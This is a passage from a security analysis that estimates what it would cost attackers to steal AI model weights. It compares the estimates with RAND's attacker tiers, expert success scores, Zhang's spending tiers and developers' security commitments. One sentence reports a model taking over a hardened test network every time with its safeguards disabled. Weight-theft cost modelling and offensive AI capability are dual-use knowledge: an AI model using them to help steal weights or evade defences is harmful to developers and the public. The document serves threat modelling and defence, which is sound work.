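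Wages matter most at OC4. A state that pays its staff $30,000 a year has $7 million left, enough for 14 exploits at $500,000 each, but at $300,000 a year the wages come to three times the budget. OC5 has $1 million per person, so it can pay $300,000 a year for three years and have $100 million left.

The budget per person-year is weak evidence that the budgets include wages. From OC1 to OC5 the total budget rises by a factor of a million, but the budget per person-year stays between $50,000 and $333,000, roughly what it costs to employ a professional. That would be a surprising coincidence if the budgets covered only purchases. However, the pattern depends on how one reads words such as "several", and bigger teams may need more exploits and servers.

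There are also reasons to leave wages out. A hobbyist who spends a few days on an attack doesn't pay himself. Governments often split staff costs across several accounts. RAND reports, for instance, that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training.

The worked estimate can be calculated with or without labour. Its middle total of $6.2 million includes $3 million for thirty staff and $1 million for the time recruiters spend on twenty approaches. Without that labour, the total is $2.2 million, which covers four exploits, one bribe and infrastructure. Excluding labour also reduces the low total from $960,000 to $260,000 and the high total from $27.7 million to $13.1 million. The labour excluded from the high total includes the cost of building a practice network.

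The next table compares the totals with each tier's ceiling. The first figure in each cell includes wages and the second leaves them out.

| Tier and ceiling | Low total ($960,000 or $260,000) | Middle total ($6.2 million or $2.2 million) | High total ($27.7 million or $13.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: $1,000 | 960 or 260 times the ceiling | 6,200 or 2,200 times | 27,700 or 13,100 times |
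| OC2: $10,000 | 96 or 26 times | 620 or 220 times | 2,770 or 1,310 times |
| OC3: $1 million | 96% or 26% of the ceiling | 6.2 or 2.2 times | 28 or 13 times |
| OC4: $10 million | 10% or 3% | 62% or 22% | 2.8 or 1.3 times |
| OC5: $1 billion | 0.1% or 0.03% | 0.6% or 0.2% | 2.8% or 1.3% |

Whether or not wages are counted, OC3 can afford the low total, OC4 the middle one and only OC5 the high one, but counting wages leaves less to spare in each case. After paying the low total, an OC3 group has $740,000 left if wages are excluded and $40,000 if they are included. With only $40,000 left, one more failed approach to an employee would put the operation over budget.

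OC4's budget covers the middle total, including wages, only because the worked estimate assumes thirty staff. If the operation employed all 100 people in RAND's definition at $100,000 each, the total would be $13.2 million, above OC4's budget ceiling.

### How much error the tiers allow

Suppose an estimate of $3 million could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true cost could then be anywhere from $300,000, which OC3 can easily afford, to $30 million, three times OC4's ceiling. A reader could not tell from the estimate whether a criminal group could pay for the operation or whether a state would have to give it unusual priority.

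The further apart two ceilings are, the more room there is for error in an estimate between them. If the cost lies between a lower ceiling *L* and an upper ceiling *U*, the estimate with the most room for error is √(*LU*), which can be wrong by a factor of √(*U*/*L*) before it crosses either ceiling. The ceilings of OC3 and OC4 differ by a factor of ten, so the estimate with the most room between them is about $3.2 million, and it can be wrong by a factor of 3.2. Between the ceilings of OC4 and OC5, that estimate is $100 million and can be wrong by a factor of ten.

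Suppose the true cost has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of ten of $3 million, and its logarithm follows a bell curve. The operation then has a 22 percent chance of being within OC3's budget, a 59 percent chance of exceeding OC3's budget but not OC4's, and a 19 percent chance of exceeding both. Narrowing the error to a factor of three raises the chance that the cost falls between the two budgets to 91 percent.

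The worked estimate, with a mean of $8.9 million, is closer to the $10 million ceiling. Assuming a bell curve, a single attempt has about a one-in-three chance of costing more than $10 million if the component costs vary independently, and about a 40 percent chance if they all rise and fall together. Both figures depend on the assumed input ranges being correct.

The ceilings are also approximate, so a difference between $9 million and $11 million means little.

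### Affording an operation and succeeding at it

A state can spend more than a tier's ceiling on an operation. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, much more than the $56 million Miller used in his comparison. If that is an annual figure and the low end is right, the country could pay for 14 operations a year at the high total of $27.7 million. An operation costing more than $10 million exceeds the standard OC4 budget, but a state can still pay for it if it wants the weights enough.

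An attacker who can pay for an attempt may still fail. At $6.2 million per attempt, OC4 can pay for one and OC5 for 161. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, independently of the others, the attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, which would cost $136 million. If the chance is one in a hundred, the attacker needs 230 attempts at a total cost of $1.4 billion, which exceeds OC5's budget. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failure may alert the developer.

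The tiers also differ in things that money doesn't easily buy, such as legal cover. RAND's experts considered such differences when they judged how likely an operation from each tier was to succeed at 38 kinds of attack. They scored each likelihood from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. The next table gives the ranges for five kinds of attack and a count for all 38.

| Kind of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
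|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
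| Number of the 38 kinds with at least a 60% chance | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The scores for individual zero-days don't fit the market prices well. OC2's $10,000 budget covers a zero-day only at the very bottom of RAND's price range, yet the experts gave this tier a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. They thought OC3 would usually succeed, though it can't afford one zero-day at RAND's top price. These attackers presumably find flaws themselves or use exploits for less valuable products. An estimate that prices every exploit at a broker's rate could therefore rule out attackers the experts considered capable.

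The scores also don't rise in proportion to the budgets. OC4 has ten times OC3's budget but only five more kinds of attack with at least a 60 percent chance of success, and its score for bribery is the same. Nine kinds of attack score 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text counts eight. They include placing a candidate, an armed break-in and a military takeover, which depend more on a state's powers than on the budget for one operation.

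RAND asked the experts to estimate these percentages for an average technology company at SL1, with only commonly available protection. An attack counted as a success if it helped the attacker towards the weights, even if copying them took several more steps. The percentages therefore don't give the chance of stealing weights from a hardened developer. RAND also says that each score represents the most capable attacker in the tier, so OC3's 60 to 80 percent for bribery doesn't describe every criminal group.

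RAND's scores for attacks aimed at a particular defence are more relevant to a hardened developer, because RAND assumes that the target has that defence. It gives OC4 only a 20 to 40 percent chance of penetrating physical hardware security, and OC5 a 40 to 60 percent chance. Both figures are for defeating that one defence, without the rest of SL4 or SL5 in place.

Multiplying the scores for several steps would not give the chance of a complete theft. Each score already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out the earlier attacks that step depends on, so multiplying would count those attacks twice. The scores also account for the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the cost and risk, so lowering a score because an attack is expensive would count the expense twice.

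RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at each security level. A defence against a particular attack goes into the lowest level whose matching tier scores above 1 for that attack, meaning a chance of success of more than 20 percent.

AI has made the team sizes in RAND's tiers a less reliable guide to what an operation can do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says that AI lets attackers work faster, against more of a target's systems and with fewer resources. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over AISI's hardened test network every time, costs $168 a run, so OC1's $1,000 would pay for five runs and OC2's $10,000 for 59. An amateur would still have to get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off, but an attacker with OC2's budget could now have better technical skills than that tier's definition suggests.

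### Tiers based on recorded spending

RAND developed its budgets with experts, while Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, looked for natural groups in data on what attackers had spent. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, is about people who might misuse an AI model rather than steal one, but its financial tiers can still be compared with RAND's.

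| Zhang's tier | Money available | Example, in 2026 dollars | Closest RAND tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010: about $75 at most | OC1 |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombing in Germany in 2006 | OC2 and the lower part of OC3 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | The September 11 attacks: about $900,000 | OC3 |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group | OC4 |
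| Substantial | Over $10 million | Sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo: about $69 million | OC5 |

Zhang's boundaries match RAND's at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million. The match is only partly independent support for RAND's budgets, because Zhang used RAND's definitions to choose which attacker features to include. Zhang's data came mainly from a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. A bombing requires different purchases from a computer intrusion, so these plots are better evidence of how much money violent groups raise than of what breaking into a company costs.

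With or without wages, the three worked totals fall into Zhang's moderate, high and substantial tiers, and into RAND's OC3, OC4 and OC5 in the same order. The match at the top is weak evidence of agreement, because Zhang's highest tier has no upper limit. The evidence is also thinnest for the most expensive operations, which matter most to a hardened developer. Zhang calls the top tier a preliminary attempt because these operations are rare and hard to reconstruct from public records.

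Zhang defines financial capacity as the money an attacker can spend on computing power, exploits, personnel and outside services. Equipment the attacker already controls belongs to a separate attribute, operational infrastructure. Because financial capacity covers hired staff, an estimator should compare these tiers with the totals that include wages.

Zhang also rates money, time, skill, knowledge, organisation and infrastructure separately, whereas RAND combines an attacker's resources into one scale. One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million who want a quick profit and will spend no more than a week on the job. The richest such group could afford the low total of $960,000, but that estimate assumes six months of work, so the group would give up long before finishing.

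Few known intrusions last as long as the worked estimate assumes. Zhang cites figures for 2025 from the security company Mandiant, in which the median intruder had been in a network for 14 days before detection. About 12 percent had been there for more than six months. The figures exclude preparation time and undetected intruders, so they probably understate how patient the best attackers are.

### What developers say they can withstand

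Anthropic's clearest public standard on weight theft comes from the 2.x versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, which it has since replaced. Under those versions, Anthropic would judge its "ASL-3" security by whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insiders compromised by a state, from that standard (Anthropic, 2026). Before then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

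ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders as well as criminal groups. A developer could meet ASL-3 and still be vulnerable to a skilled employee who wanted to copy the weights.

The phrase "non-state attackers" doesn't imply a budget either. The Conti group and Aum Shinrikyo were both non-state attackers, and Aum spent about seven times OC4's ceiling on its sarin programme. The ASL-3 standard doesn't contain a $1 million figure, so meeting it doesn't imply that a theft would cost more than that.

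In October 2024, Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3. More than one person would have to authorise access to the weights, and decoys, including fake weights, would help reveal intruders. In the worked estimate, the authorisation rule could mean the attacker has to recruit more employees, and the decoys would raise the chance that an attempt fails. Anthropic did not say how much either would add to an attacker's costs.

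The earlier policy used "if-then" commitments, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the policy's February 2026 rewrite. If a model reached a certain capability level, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety plans. Anthropic says the goals in those plans are "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its progress.

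Attacks by states were part of the reason for the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, says that Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited RAND's view that strong protection against states was not yet possible. The middle total of $6.2 million is within the budget of OC4's standard state operations, so protection only against non-state attackers would leave out the attackers most likely to have that much money.

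*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest assessment of its models, says the policy also has no formal threshold for a model's hacking ability. But the post identifies hacking ability as the biggest cause of changes in that assessment, including in its appendix on the security of the weights.

Zhang compared how twelve developers described attackers in policies published by April 2026. Seven of the twelve described who might misuse a model for hacking, usually by skill or resources, with phrases such as "professional hackers" and "a moderately skilled actor". Only Magic, a developer of AI coding tools, named a sum of money. Its 2024 policy considered whether a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power could use Magic's model to break critical infrastructure. The $1 million is therefore not an estimate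 of what it would cost to steal the model.

Because Zhang collected descriptions of misuse, the comparison doesn't establish what every developer promises about theft. One quotation, from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, does connect the two. It says that the people a model would help most with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as RAND's OC3 groups. Since OC3's budget goes up to $1 million, this is the closest any quoted passage comes to putting a price on theft. But it is a prediction about who would try to steal the weights, and Google DeepMind could be right about them without knowing how much it would cost to defeat its own defences.
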